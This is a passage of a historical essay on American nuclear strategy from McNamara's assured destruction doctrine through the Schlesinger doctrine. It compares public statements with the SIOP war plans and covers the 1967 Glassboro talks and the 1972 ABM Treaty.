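One of these was money. If the United States had to be able to destroy Soviet weapons, then every new Soviet missile required two or three more American warheads, and the Air Force could always show that it needed more. McNamara's November memorandum on first-strike forces was part of this argument, since it concerned the budget he would send to Congress in January. By telling the country that the proper target was the enemy's forces, he had made it harder for himself to say how many weapons were enough.

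The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested American nuclear superiority in practice. McNamara said afterwards that the United States could not turn its 20-to-1 advantage into usable military power, because it could never be sure of destroying enough of the Soviet warheads. At Ann Arbor he had proposed a way to fight a nuclear war with less damage, but during the crisis he and Kennedy were concerned with avoiding any step that might start one.

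McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, pressed NATO's ministers for more conventional forces when they met again in Paris on 13–15 December, according to the State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Missions*. The call for these forces had been the least dramatic part of McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, and he kept arguing for them for years. NATO did not formally give up massive retaliation until 1967, and McNamara complained that even then it never raised the troops the new strategy needed.

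McNamara's private advice had gone further. He recalled telling Kennedy that he could conceive of no circumstances in which the United States should use nuclear weapons first, and he thought this was in 1962. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he remembered saying the same to President Johnson in late 1963. While he was in office, NATO's declared strategy was to use nuclear weapons first if it had to, and he did not contradict it in public.

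## 1963 to 1968: assured destruction in public, military targets in the war plan

By the end of 1962 McNamara needed a way to say how many nuclear weapons were enough, and the strategy he had announced at Ann Arbor could not provide one. Over the next year he and his analysts developed assured destruction as a test for judging budget requests. By 1967 he was publicly presenting it as the essence of American strategy, while the planners at Omaha kept preparing to attack mainly military targets.

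### A rule for buying weapons

The analysts assumed a worst case in which the Soviet Union struck first in a well-executed surprise attack. They estimated how many American missiles and bombers would survive, work properly and get through Soviet defences, then calculated the damage their warheads would do to Soviet society. If the damage reached a stated level, they considered the American force large enough.

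This rule leads to a very different warhead requirement from counterforce. American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, puts the Soviet force in 1968 at 858 intercontinental missiles. Destroying them all, at two or three warheads each, would take some 1,700 to 2,600 warheads. Assured destruction needs a few hundred warheads to reach their targets, whether the Soviet Union has 300 missiles or 3,000. Growth in the Soviet force matters only if it lets Moscow destroy more of the American force on the ground or stop more of it on the way. This is why McNamara came to worry so much about Soviet missile defences.

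McNamara did not at first present assured destruction as the whole strategy. In January 1964 he told Congress that American forces could destroy the Soviet Union, China and their allies "as national societies", and could also limit damage to the United States by destroying their means of making war. American Foreign Relations argues that the two aims are inconsistent, since nobody needs to destroy the arsenal of an obliterated nation. But missiles in silos and submarines can outlast a country's cities, and limiting damage meant destroying those missiles before launch. In the same period he rejected the idea of building forces only to retaliate against cities, and said he knew of no responsible Pentagon official who supported it.

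An official paper that the National Security Archive has published ranks assured destruction, a "vital first objective" to be met in full, above limiting damage. Limiting damage called for a mixture of offensive weapons, missile defences and shelters, which the paper compares to a series of sieves that would each catch some of the incoming warheads.

Limiting damage to an acceptable level already looked difficult. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who reported to the White House on secret studies of how a nuclear war would go, told Kennedy that the United States could not avoid unacceptable damage "no matter what we do" (National Security Archive 2018, *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union as "Viable" Societies*). If Johnson was right, money for limiting damage would buy little, and assured destruction was the only aim the Pentagon could fully achieve.

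### The damage criterion

McNamara changed the required level of damage several times. He gave the early figures to the president in secret and the later ones to Congress in his annual statements.

| Date | Share of Soviet population killed | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 (secret) | 30% | 50%, and 150 cities |
| February 1965 | 25% to 33% | about 67% |
| January 1967 | 20% to 25% | 50% to 67% |
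| January 1968 | 20% to 25% | 50% |

The National Institute for Public Policy dates the last pair of figures to 1964, but McNamara reached them only in stages in his public statements. The required death toll fell while the Soviet arsenal was growing, which would be odd if the number measured what it took to frighten Soviet leaders.

Alain Enthoven ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which did the calculations. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), he and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the criterion as a judgment that McNamara reached and the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The State Department's summary of their account includes the start of a table showing the damage that different numbers of warheads would do if they arrived. Each warhead in the table is equivalent to one megaton, roughly 70 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The last column below,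 which divides the extra deaths by the extra warheads, is not in their book.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
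| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The returns fall because planners would aim the first warheads at the largest cities. After 400 warheads, the remaining targets would be smaller towns with fewer people and little surviving industry. Doubling the force to 800 would add only nine percentage points to the share of the population killed and one to the share of industry destroyed, so an Air Force general who wanted 400 more warheads had to explain their purpose.

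The figures are less exact than they look. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, found that the Pentagon's 1967 calculations counted deaths from blast and apparently ignored fallout and the collapse of the economy. They estimated that blast and fire from about 50 megaton-equivalents would destroy half the urban area of the Soviet Union. Correcting the table would make the extra warheads look even less useful.

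A paper published by Brookings (2012) calls the method comforting because it seems to answer how much is enough with mathematical precision. But while planners could calculate deaths from physics and census figures, nobody could calculate how many deaths would deter Soviet leaders. American Foreign Relations quotes Kerry Kartchner, an American arms negotiator, who found little evidence that McNamara had considered actual Soviet thinking when he decided what deterrence required.

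McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought the assured destruction criterion was far too high. He wrote in the late 1960s that any real political leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". If he was right, a hundred warheads would deter as well as 400, and the criterion was useful mainly for stopping the Pentagon from buying thousands more.

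### What SIOP-63 would have attacked

The war plan of these years differed from the public doctrine. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how officers prepared SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962. The Joint Chiefs' instructions reached Omaha on 30 October 1961, and the Chiefs approved the finished plan on 19 June 1962, three days after the Ann Arbor speech. Its basic structure lasted until a new plan replaced it in 1976.

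The planners divided the targets into three tasks:

- Task I, later called Alpha, covered nuclear forces, such as bomber bases, missile sites and submarine bases.
- Task II, or Bravo, covered other military targets outside the main cities, such as tactical airfields and transport.
- Task III, or Charlie, covered military targets inside cities, together with selected industry and government controls.

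For Task III, the Chiefs allocated enough weapons to do significant damage to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

The president had five options. If he had evidence that a Soviet attack was coming, he could pre-empt it by ordering Task I alone, or Tasks I and II together. If the attack was already on its way, he could order Task I, Tasks I and II, or all three. Whichever he chose, he could also spare China or any of the Soviet Union's East European allies. The planners claimed that these choices allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action.

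Many of these choices would have been hard to use. The Chiefs told the planners to favour the option that attacked everything wherever the options competed for weapons. In 1962 there were too few missiles to keep any in a protected reserve. The planning staff's former deputy director, Vice Admiral Parker, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack well enough for Washington to choose an option. Washington also might not have been able to spare China. In March 1964 President Johnson approved instructions for commanders who could not reach any surviving leader after a Soviet attack on the United States. Until 1968 these instructions directed them to strike the whole communist bloc, including China, except Yugoslavia.

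The share of the plan aimed at military targets is not public, because government censors deleted the number of aim points for each task from the Air Force history. One Pentagon calculation for a war in 1967 assigned 510 warheads to cities and industry and more than 1,900 to bomber bases, air defences, missile sites, naval bases and nuclear stores. On that evidence, about four-fifths of the weapons would have gone to military targets. The calculation concerned the forces the country might need, so it is only a guide to the plan. Task III also contained military targets.

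The war plan's emphasis on military targets seems to have lasted. In 1969 its smallest option, a pre-emptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces, would have used about 1,750 weapons, more than four times the 400 in McNamara's calculations. By 1971, according to the National Security Archive, a pre-emptive strike on nuclear targets in both the Soviet Union and China would have used about 3,200.

The gap between public statements and war plans therefore grew after Ann Arbor. McNamara's speech there in June 1962 had matched SIOP-63 fairly well, since both put enemy forces first and allowed the president to hold back from attacking cities. McNamara later changed his public account, but the planners kept the earlier priorities. In a secret review of the guidance in June 1964, the Joint Staff still called attacks on cities a "secondary concern". It repeated McNamara's Ann Arbor argument that these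 attacks should be kept in a separate option, because striking cities at once could bring automatic destruction of American cities.

McNamara's public threat of assured destruction was real, but it described the last resort in a war plan with several earlier steps, two of which were pre-emptive. The planners reserved their most survivable weapons, the Polaris submarines, for cities and industry, so that the United States could destroy them under any conditions. The 1964 guidance also had an option intended to finish the Soviet Union as a "viable" society, and the Joint Staff considered measuring that option's success mainly by the number of people killed. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* is right about the plan's priorities but overstates the case when it argues that McNamara neglected to change SIOP-63 and so assured destruction "never went into actual effect".

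### Why the public account changed and the plan did not

Budget politics best explains the change in the public account. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the assured-destruction test did not show how the United States would use its forces in a war. Henry Rowen, a former deputy assistant secretary under McNamara, made the same point in *Formulating Strategic Doctrine*, a 1975 paper for a government commission. By his account, the doctrine gave McNamara a way to judge how large a force was enough and a basis for refusing the services' requests, and it impressed on Congress and the public how terrible a nuclear war would be.

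The restraint was only partial. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles in his plans for 1968 to 1972, but recommended fitting 400 of them with several warheads each that could strike separate targets. He also recommended buying 31 submarines' worth of Poseidon missiles, which would eventually carry about ten warheads apiece. The Pentagon justified these weapons as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, which a force built for assured destruction had to be able to do, but they also gave the SIOP thousands more warheads for military targets.

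The Australian strategist Desmond Ball doubted that the criterion had determined the size of the force. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), he traced the number of missiles to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. The timing supports his account, since the administration had settled on most of its missile force before McNamara told Congress about the criterion in 1965. The criterion was more useful for defending that force against demands for a bigger one.

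A wish to reassure the public is a weaker explanation. Assured destruction was simpler than a doctrine of controlled nuclear war, and it avoided suggesting that Washington thought such a war bearable. But McNamara's message that only Soviet fear could protect Americans was not very comforting. It was also more candid than the war plan, SIOP-63, which aimed in part to limit damage to "a level consistent with national survival and independence". General Johnson had told Kennedy that unacceptable damage was unavoidable.

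McNamara first wrote down the assured destruction criterion in secret, for his own president, so the doctrine did not originate in a wish to teach Moscow. That wish became important in 1967, when he was trying to stop a race in missile defences.

The planners' inertia explains much of the rest of the gap between public doctrine and the war plan. General Thomas Power, who headed Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, had thought the SIOP-62 instructions good enough to reuse for SIOP-63. Preparing the new plan took a staff of 186 about eight months, partly because each of the 1,712 aircraft could have a different target under each option, and few people wanted to start again.

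The generals' resistance to McNamara only partly explains the gap between public doctrine and the war plan. In June 1964 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned the priority on military targets and asked whether the planners should give more weight to urban and industrial ones. McNamara had accepted SIOP-63 without revision and praised Power's staff. He also believed that in a real war he and the president could improvise an attack without relying on the plan's options, which may be why he did not press for new ones. In *Moving Targets* (1989), Scott Sagan also concluded that American planners kept military targets at the centre of the plan throughout these years.

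### Glassboro, June 1967

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to intercept incoming warheads. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American system to defend 25 cities, and Congress had voted money to prepare for one. McNamara thought both countries were about to waste a great deal of money.

McNamara set out the reasoning in a secret discussion. If the United States built a $10 billion defence system and Moscow did nothing, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens, and Soviet retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. Soviet planners, who assumed that the Americans would strike first, could not accept this. They would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would have to expand its defences and its offensive forces in response. After two decades both countries would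 be poorer and no safer. McNamara was right that Soviet planners assumed an American first strike, and two of the five options in the American war plan gave them some reason to.

President Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967, and brought McNamara with him. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, McNamara urged Kosygin over lunch on the first day to agree to limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that the trouble came mainly from offensive weapons, and asked what mankind could hope to gain by banning defences while the offensive race went on. He said he would agree with McNamara only if the two governments considered everything together.

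McNamara answered that this was what he was proposing, but Kosygin was not satisfied. He had read a recent speech in which McNamara said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem. That afternoon he told Johnson he was still shocked by it. Johnson thought Kosygin had misunderstood and repeatedly asked him when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin gave no date and said on the second day that the two sides should first discuss the Middle East and the war in Vietnam.

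American accounts of Kosygin's mood differ. A caption by the National Security Archive (2021), in *Strategic Stability during the Middle Cold War*, calls him bemused. American Foreign Relations says he was infuriated by a proposal he thought immoral, and attributes his reaction to the Soviet Union's enormous losses to an invader in the Second World War. Whether bemused or infuriated, he understood the claim about costs well enough to object to it, and he found its weak point, since a ban on defences alone would leave each population exposed to a growing number of missiles.

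The setting may also have hurt McNamara's case. A Soviet diplomat later told an American official, in a conversation that the National Security Archive has published, that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, because the audience had inhibited him. The diplomat had found him much more convincing when the two of them talked alone. He also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that opponents of an agreement, apparently in the military, could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer. Some Soviet officials were therefore arguing for limits by then.

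### San Francisco, September 1967

In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara gave the fullest public statement of assured destruction, which he called the essence of deterrence (McNamara 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). He said an attacker had to face "the certainty of suicide", for its society as well as its armed forces.

McNamara also said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith's table gives slightly different figures for 400 warheads, with fewer people killed and more industry destroyed. By McNamara's figures, the United States had at least five times as many weapons on alert as its own criterion called for, not counting the rest of its arsenal. He explained the excess by saying that planners had to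 assume the worst plausible case.

McNamara promised that the United States would never let another country acquire a first-strike capability. Soviet readers would have been more interested in American plans for striking first. His speech presented the United States as responding to an attack and gave no hint of SIOP-63's pre-emptive options.

McNamara ended the speech with an announcement that fit awkwardly with the argument he had made at Glassboro. After saying that a large defence against Soviet missiles would only provoke Moscow to build more missiles, he announced that the United States would deploy a light defence against China. That autumn, according to a transcript held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), he named the system Sentinel and restated assured destruction as the basis of deterrence. According to American Foreign Relations, he looked hypocritical. His position was defensible,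 since a few interceptors could not stop hundreds of Soviet missiles, but a Soviet general would have noticed that a light system could be expanded.

Any government could call missile defence foolish, whatever it planned to do. Leaving American cities open to Soviet missiles was a more credible signal that the United States did not intend to strike first, because a government planning a first strike would badly want to stop the retaliation. The decision to deploy the Sentinel missile defence system weakened that signal three months after McNamara had explained it to Kosygin.

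### Did the argument lead to the 1972 treaty?

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty, which limited both countries to 100 interceptors at each of two sites. Five years earlier Kosygin had called it pointless to ban defences and leave offensive weapons alone. McNamara's admirers can therefore argue that he changed Soviet minds. The order of events fits that claim, and the diplomat's account of a long internal debate suggests that American arguments could have helped Soviet officials who already favoured limits. American and Soviet scientists were discussing the same ideas at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on arms control.

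A simpler explanation is that Moscow got what Kosygin had asked for, limits on offensive and defensive weapons together. On the day they signed the treaty in 1972, the two governments signed an agreement freezing the number of their offensive missile launchers. Moscow could also accept a freeze more easily by then, because it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles.

Cost and technology would have pushed both governments the same way even without persuasion. McNamara's memorandum put the cost of the Poseidon programme at $3.2 billion over five years, about a third of the price of his example missile defence, and Poseidon's many warheads could overwhelm the defences either side could then build. The Soviet Union had installed only 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow. Feiveson and his colleagues see the treaty as an admission that defence offered no hope of escape. A government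 can decide that interceptors do not work without accepting McNamara's view that working ones would be dangerous.

Moscow also had reason to want to stop the American missile defence programme. Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant to protect missile silos and defend against China, and the Senate had kept it alive in 1969 by a single vote. The Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Rationale* (1972), written three months before the treaty, reviewed both the programme's technical progress and the arms talks. Soviet leaders who expected the Americans to build the better system would want a treaty whatever they thought of assured destruction.

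The explanations predict different behaviour after 1972. If Soviet leaders had accepted McNamara's whole argument, they should have lost interest in weapons for destroying American missiles in their silos, because these threatened the retaliation on which his kind of stability depended. Instead they deployed large, accurate missiles with several warheads each. The United States did much the same, so this is weak evidence that Moscow was uniquely unpersuaded, but it does suggest that the treaty rested on a narrower agreement about defences. McNamara probably helped to put missile defence on the agenda, but cost, technology and the bargaining over Safeguard did more to shape the treaty's terms. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials revealed more about their planners' private conclusions.

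### A condition and a policy

Mutual assured destruction is more accurately called a condition the superpowers were in, although it is often described as the strategy of both. Two countries are in it when each could destroy the other's society even after being struck first, whatever their intentions, target lists or public statements. Only the United States declared assured destruction as a policy, first to justify its weapons purchases and then to explain its deterrent. Donald Brennan, an American strategist who disliked the idea, later popularized the acronym MAD to ridicule it.

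Mutual assured destruction can exist even when it is not the policy. Feiveson and his colleagues calculated that in 1985, after years of buying counterforce weapons, neither superpower could have destroyed more than about half of the other's strategic arsenal in a crisis. They thought an attacker would need to reduce that arsenal a hundredfold even to begin escaping retaliation. American planners could therefore aim most of their warheads at Soviet forces and still be unable to save American cities. Bundy called this "existential deterrence", meaning that the mere possibility of catastrophe deters, whatever the war plans contain.

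A policy of assured destruction can also exist before mutual deterrence is secure. Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist who took part in the talks with Soviet colleagues, wrote in 1967 that the "condition of mutual deterrence" was unpleasant to live by but had worked. Feiveson and his colleagues, however, date a secure Soviet second-strike force only to the early 1970s. When McNamara asked the Soviets at Glassboro to give up their defences and rely on retaliation, they were the weaker side, and their leaders could not be sure that enough of their missiles would survive an American attack.

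## 1969 to 1976: the Schlesinger doctrine and limited nuclear options

On 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration, President Nixon went to the Pentagon for his first briefing on the SIOP. Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the options startled Nixon and his national security assistant, Henry Kissinger, partly because they could not imagine using any of them in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. The plan was still essentially SIOP-63, with the same five options. In May Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the Boeing 707 from which he would have commanded a nuclear war. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon had asked many questions about how many people the attacks would kill.

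Nixon and Kissinger wanted limited nuclear options, which were planned strikes with few weapons on selected targets, intended to end a war before it became general. James Schlesinger, secretary of defence from July 1973 to November 1975, made the idea public, and it became known as the Schlesinger doctrine. In the 1960s McNamara had talked about destroying cities while his planners aimed mostly at military targets. Declared doctrine and war plans differed again in 1974, when Schlesinger announced a policy of small, controlled strikes about two years before the new war plan took effect.

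### Why parity made the old threat hard to believe

By the early 1970s the two arsenals were at rough parity. The SIOP's first task was still to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, but a committee under Kissinger found in a 1971 study that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability". In *Nuclear Policy*, a memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger called the idea of winning an unlimited nuclear war increasingly irrational, because the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike.

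Parity also made the plan a poor threat. The smallest option in recent versions used 2,500 warheads, and a president who ordered it to save a West German town would expect to lose American cities in reply. In 1970 Nixon asked Congress whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians, knowing that mass slaughter of Americans would follow. He was describing McNamara's public doctrine, not his own war plan, which included a retaliatory option against military targets outside cities. But that option used some 3,200 weapons, and few people in Moscow could have told it from an attack on cities.

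The reformers needed Moscow to find the threat of a limited strike much more believable than the threat of an all-out attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing some territory is worth 10 to Moscow (*G*) and that an all-out American attack would do it 1,000 in damage (*L*). The threat deters Moscow if Moscow puts the chance that it is real above *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 1%. For a strike with a few weapons that did only 50 in damage, that chance would have to be above about 17%, so the smaller threat has to be about 17 times as believable to deter the same seizure.

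Reformers thought it easily was. Payne (2019), in *James Schlesinger's Lifelong Creed of Public Service and the Schlesinger Doctrine*, quotes Schlesinger's judgment that the credibility of a massive reply to a limited attack had sunk "close to zero". Anyone who agreed with Bundy that the mere possibility of catastrophe deters could answer that 2% of 1,000 was plenty. But if Moscow saw a one-in-ten chance that a small strike would grow into general war, its expected loss from the strike would rise from 50 to 145, and a threat only about 6% likely to be carried out would be enough to deter it. Limited options would then deter partly because they might escalate, although the policy was meant to keep them limited.

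### The working group's report of 1973

Kissinger asked for smaller options throughout 1969 and 1970 and got little from the Pentagon. One study he ordered concluded that no American command centre had both the survivability and the capability needed to run a limited nuclear war. Early in 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, gave the question to a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. In February 1973 Kissinger widened the work into a review by several departments under National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169), again chaired by Foster. The group's report is dated 8 June 1973, though historians often date it to July, when Schlesinger forwarded it to the White House with praise. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published it as *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*.

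The group admitted in writing that there was a gap between official statements and war plans. The public thought American missiles threatened population and industry, and officials' statements left the targets unnamed, but planners put most of their effort into attacking military forces. The group explained that the Pentagon had bought enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities even after a very bad surprise attack, and planners had then aimed the surplus at military targets.

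It proposed four kinds of attack:

- Major Attack Options were massive strikes on the Soviet Union, China or their allies, much like the existing SIOP.
- Selected Attack Options were parts of the military portion of a major attack, against one region or one class of targets.
- Limited Nuclear Options were smaller still, and planners might design them during a crisis.
- Regional Nuclear Options used weapons already in a theatre against the forces attacking there.

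The smaller attacks were part of a theory called control of escalation. The United States would strike a narrow set of targets, enough to stop the enemy's advance. It would leave the enemy's national command posts and warning systems alone, so that enemy leaders could see how small the attack was and restrain their own forces. It would hold back attacks on things those leaders valued more, and offer to negotiate while still threatening them. The group acknowledged that this might fail against an enemy with no limit to what it would suffer or no means to pause and reconsider.

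If it failed, the planners would target whatever the enemy needed to recover as a great power after the war, including its government, key industries and conventional army. The group thought this would threaten the Soviet regime, its technocrats and its military more directly than a general threat to the population would. Some members doubted that the change would make much difference, since most of these targets were in populated areas. Nobody in the group claimed to know what would deter Moscow. Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, treats Schlesinger as an originator of deterrence tailored to a particular adversary. The list of Soviet power blocs supports that reading, though the list was based on American ideas of what Soviet leaders valued.

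The group also planned what the government should say about the new doctrine, apparently more carefully than McNamara's staff had before Ann Arbor. It wanted some disclosure so that leaders of other nuclear powers would consider controlling a nuclear war instead of replying automatically. It thought Moscow might take the emphasis on restraint as weakness, might respect the United States more for a practical policy, or might react little because the doctrine matched what Soviet leaders already believed about American plans. The group recommended explaining the doctrine gradually, without dramatic statements, as an evolution of existing policy. It estimated that the actual planning would take 24 months after the president approved the idea.

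### January 1974: the announcement comes first

Kissinger recommended the change to Nixon in a memorandum that Payne dates to 7 January 1974. He told Nixon that the presidential guidance "would not be made public" and that departments would describe it as a refinement of existing policy. He asked for authority to sign the order himself, and Nixon wrote on the memorandum, "RN will sign."

*Counterforce Ten Years Later*, a February newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that Schlesinger had revealed a change in strategy on 10 January. He said that some months earlier he had begun to make American missiles more accurate, that they were now aimed at Soviet military targets, and that the United States was preparing for nuclear wars short of an all-out one. Burr describes these as informal remarks to the press in which Schlesinger put his own emphasis on counterforce. Time's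 *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* recalled that he had already disclosed a counterforce change the previous summer, soon after taking office.

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 1973 | Working group completes its report | No |
| 13 July 1973 | Schlesinger sends the report to Kissinger | No |
| 10 January 1974 | Schlesinger tells the press about the new targeting | Yes |
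| 17 January 1974 | Nixon signs NSDM-242 | No |
| 4 March 1974 | Schlesinger publishes his annual report | Yes |
| 3 April 1974 | Schlesinger issues employment guidance to the planners | No |
| Early 1976 | SIOP-5, the first plan written to that guidance, takes effect | No |

Schlesinger made the announcement a week before Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) and nearly three months before the Joint Chiefs received detailed instructions. The day he signed it, Nixon also ordered a study of which weapons the country should buy to support the policy, according to the National Security Council's *Policy for Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1974). Schlesinger had therefore told the press about more accurate missiles before the government had decided its rules for acquiring them.

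American planners had aimed at Soviet military forces since the first SIOP, so Schlesinger was disclosing a practice more than a decade old. The idea of fighting small nuclear wars was new, but the smallest option available to Nixon that day still used thousands of weapons.

NSDM-242 ordered the director of central intelligence to assess how Moscow and Beijing would react. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had contributed a paper on the subject to the 1973 review, but the government commissioned this fuller study only after Schlesinger had spoken publicly. The CIA completed it on 1 August, almost seven months after his remarks.

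### The secret order and the public account

In NSDM-242, Nixon ordered a wide range of limited options whose limits the United States could communicate "clearly and credibly" to the enemy, as quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). The options were meant to show a determination to resist, "coupled with a desire to exercise restraint". The attacks had to leave important targets untouched but under threat of a later strike, and give enemy leaders time to reconsider. The most critical aim in a nuclear war was to end it early, on terms acceptable to the United States and its allies, at the lowest feasible level of violence.

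In public Schlesinger described much the same policy. The same day as his annual report, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that earlier options involved thousands of weapons and that he wanted some involving as few as a "handful". He wrote in the report that throughout a war the United States would hold back its ability to destroy cities, to persuade the enemy not to attack American ones. McNamara had proposed this at Ann Arbor in 1962, when the Soviet Union had too few protected missiles to wait and bargain. Conditions were better by 1974, because the Soviet Union could keep a large reserve safe in silos and submarines.

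On other subjects, Schlesinger's public account left out parts of the secret one. In *Schlesingers case* (7 February 1974), the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported him promising "no early recourse to nuclear weapons" and asking for more conventional troops. The working group whose report he had endorsed proposed that commanders be ready to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, as well as late in one or in reply to a nuclear attack. It had also found situations in which a limited first use might be the least bad choice. Schlesinger could have sincerely preferred not to use nuclear weapons early while preparing to do so, and NATO had never promised not to. But someone who heard only his public account would have thought the threshold for nuclear use was higher than the planners did.

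He also wrote that the new options did not include a disarming first strike, because neither country could carry one out. A 1972 interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 62 missile submarines with 950 launchers, and American missiles could not destroy submarines hidden at sea. But American planners had not given up the option of attacking first. The working group had given Soviet land-based missiles a higher priority as targets if the United States struck first than if it retaliated, when many silos would be empty.

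Schlesinger's April guidance, *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1974), set separate priorities for the two situations. One of its selected options was meant to neutralise the Soviet nuclear threat to the United States. Its targets were missile sites, submarine ports, bomber bases, nuclear stores, and the sensors and communications that Soviet leaders would need to launch their missiles in time. The planners left out urban targets, and the president could spare the command posts and sensors. Even so, a Soviet officer who saw the full target list would have had trouble telling this option from the start of a first strike.

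Schlesinger was more candid about how far the work had progressed. He wrote in March that officials already had a long list of possible targets and that "now we are grouping them into operation plans". He also told Congress that the United States had had large options other than attacking cities for many years, "despite the rhetoric of assured destruction". No earlier secretary of defence had so plainly rejected his predecessors' public doctrine. A careful Soviet reader could learn more about the actual SIOP from his report than from anything McNamara had said in 1967.

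### What Schlesinger wanted Moscow to read

Schlesinger's annual report, published in extracts as *Strategic Forces* (1974), was formally addressed to Congress but included several warnings to the Soviet government.

Schlesinger's plainest message concerned limited attacks. Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to strike targets other than cities, he wrote, so the United States needed to match them and be certain that the Soviet Union had "no misunderstanding on this point". He wanted to ensure that American plans, doctrine and command systems "have—and are seen to have" the necessary flexibility. A "venturesome opponent" had to know about all these capabilities. The practical reason for publishing was that Soviet generals who knew nothing of the limited options might attempt a small attack, believing that Washington would have to choose between doing nothing and bringing about its own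 destruction.

In another passage, on the Soviet weapons programme, Schlesinger addressed the Soviet negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two governments were trying to replace the 1972 freeze with a lasting treaty. The Soviet Union had tested four new intercontinental missiles the previous year. He calculated that if it deployed the three heavier ones, its land-based force could carry some 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each, enough to threaten most American missile silos. He called that "impermissible" and promised that the United States would match such a force if it had to, but would join in cuts "with enthusiasm and alacrity" if Moscow preferred them.

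He made the offer and the threat together so that each could reinforce the other. But the threat also involved buying weapons, which made the doctrine of restraint look like an argument for more of them. The working group had warned that imprecise public statements would imply purchases the government did not intend, and that the Soviet Union might respond with new weapons of its own.

### Doubts inside the government

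General John Meyer commanded Strategic Air Command, whose staff had to write the options, and he was one of the sceptics. In April 1973 he told a visiting official that he doubted the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly during a crisis.

Kissinger was more hopeful, telling colleagues in August 1973 that Soviet leaders would be "looking for excuses not to escalate". William Colby, soon to be director of central intelligence, answered that they might escalate through misunderstanding. At the same meeting Kissinger said his nightmare was that, with Soviet power growing and trouble at home, "someone might decide to take a run at us". He wanted the Joint Chiefs to start planning at once, as though Nixon had already signed the directive. A general from the Joint Staff told him the planning would take up to two years.

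In December, members of Kissinger's planning staff at the State Department, where he was now secretary, warned in a paper that the policy might weaken deterrence and make officials overconfident about nuclear escalation. Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

Kissinger disagreed with the military over the size of the options. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who interviewed many of the participants, writes in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that officers brought Kissinger a limited option for a Soviet invasion of Iran. It used nearly 200 nuclear weapons, and he was appalled that they called it limited. They returned with a plan to block the invasion roads with two or three weapons. Kissinger did not like this either, because he thought Moscow would see such a small strike as a sign of fear.

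His complaint was reasonable. A strike large enough to stop an army might look like the start of general war, and one small enough to look restrained might mainly convince the enemy that the president was afraid to do more. In notes of a discussion published by Unredacted (2015), which seem to date from August 1972, an official says Nixon's method in earlier crises was to push "so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy. Limited options rested on the opposite idea, that a visibly careful opponent would be more believable.

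### The public argument

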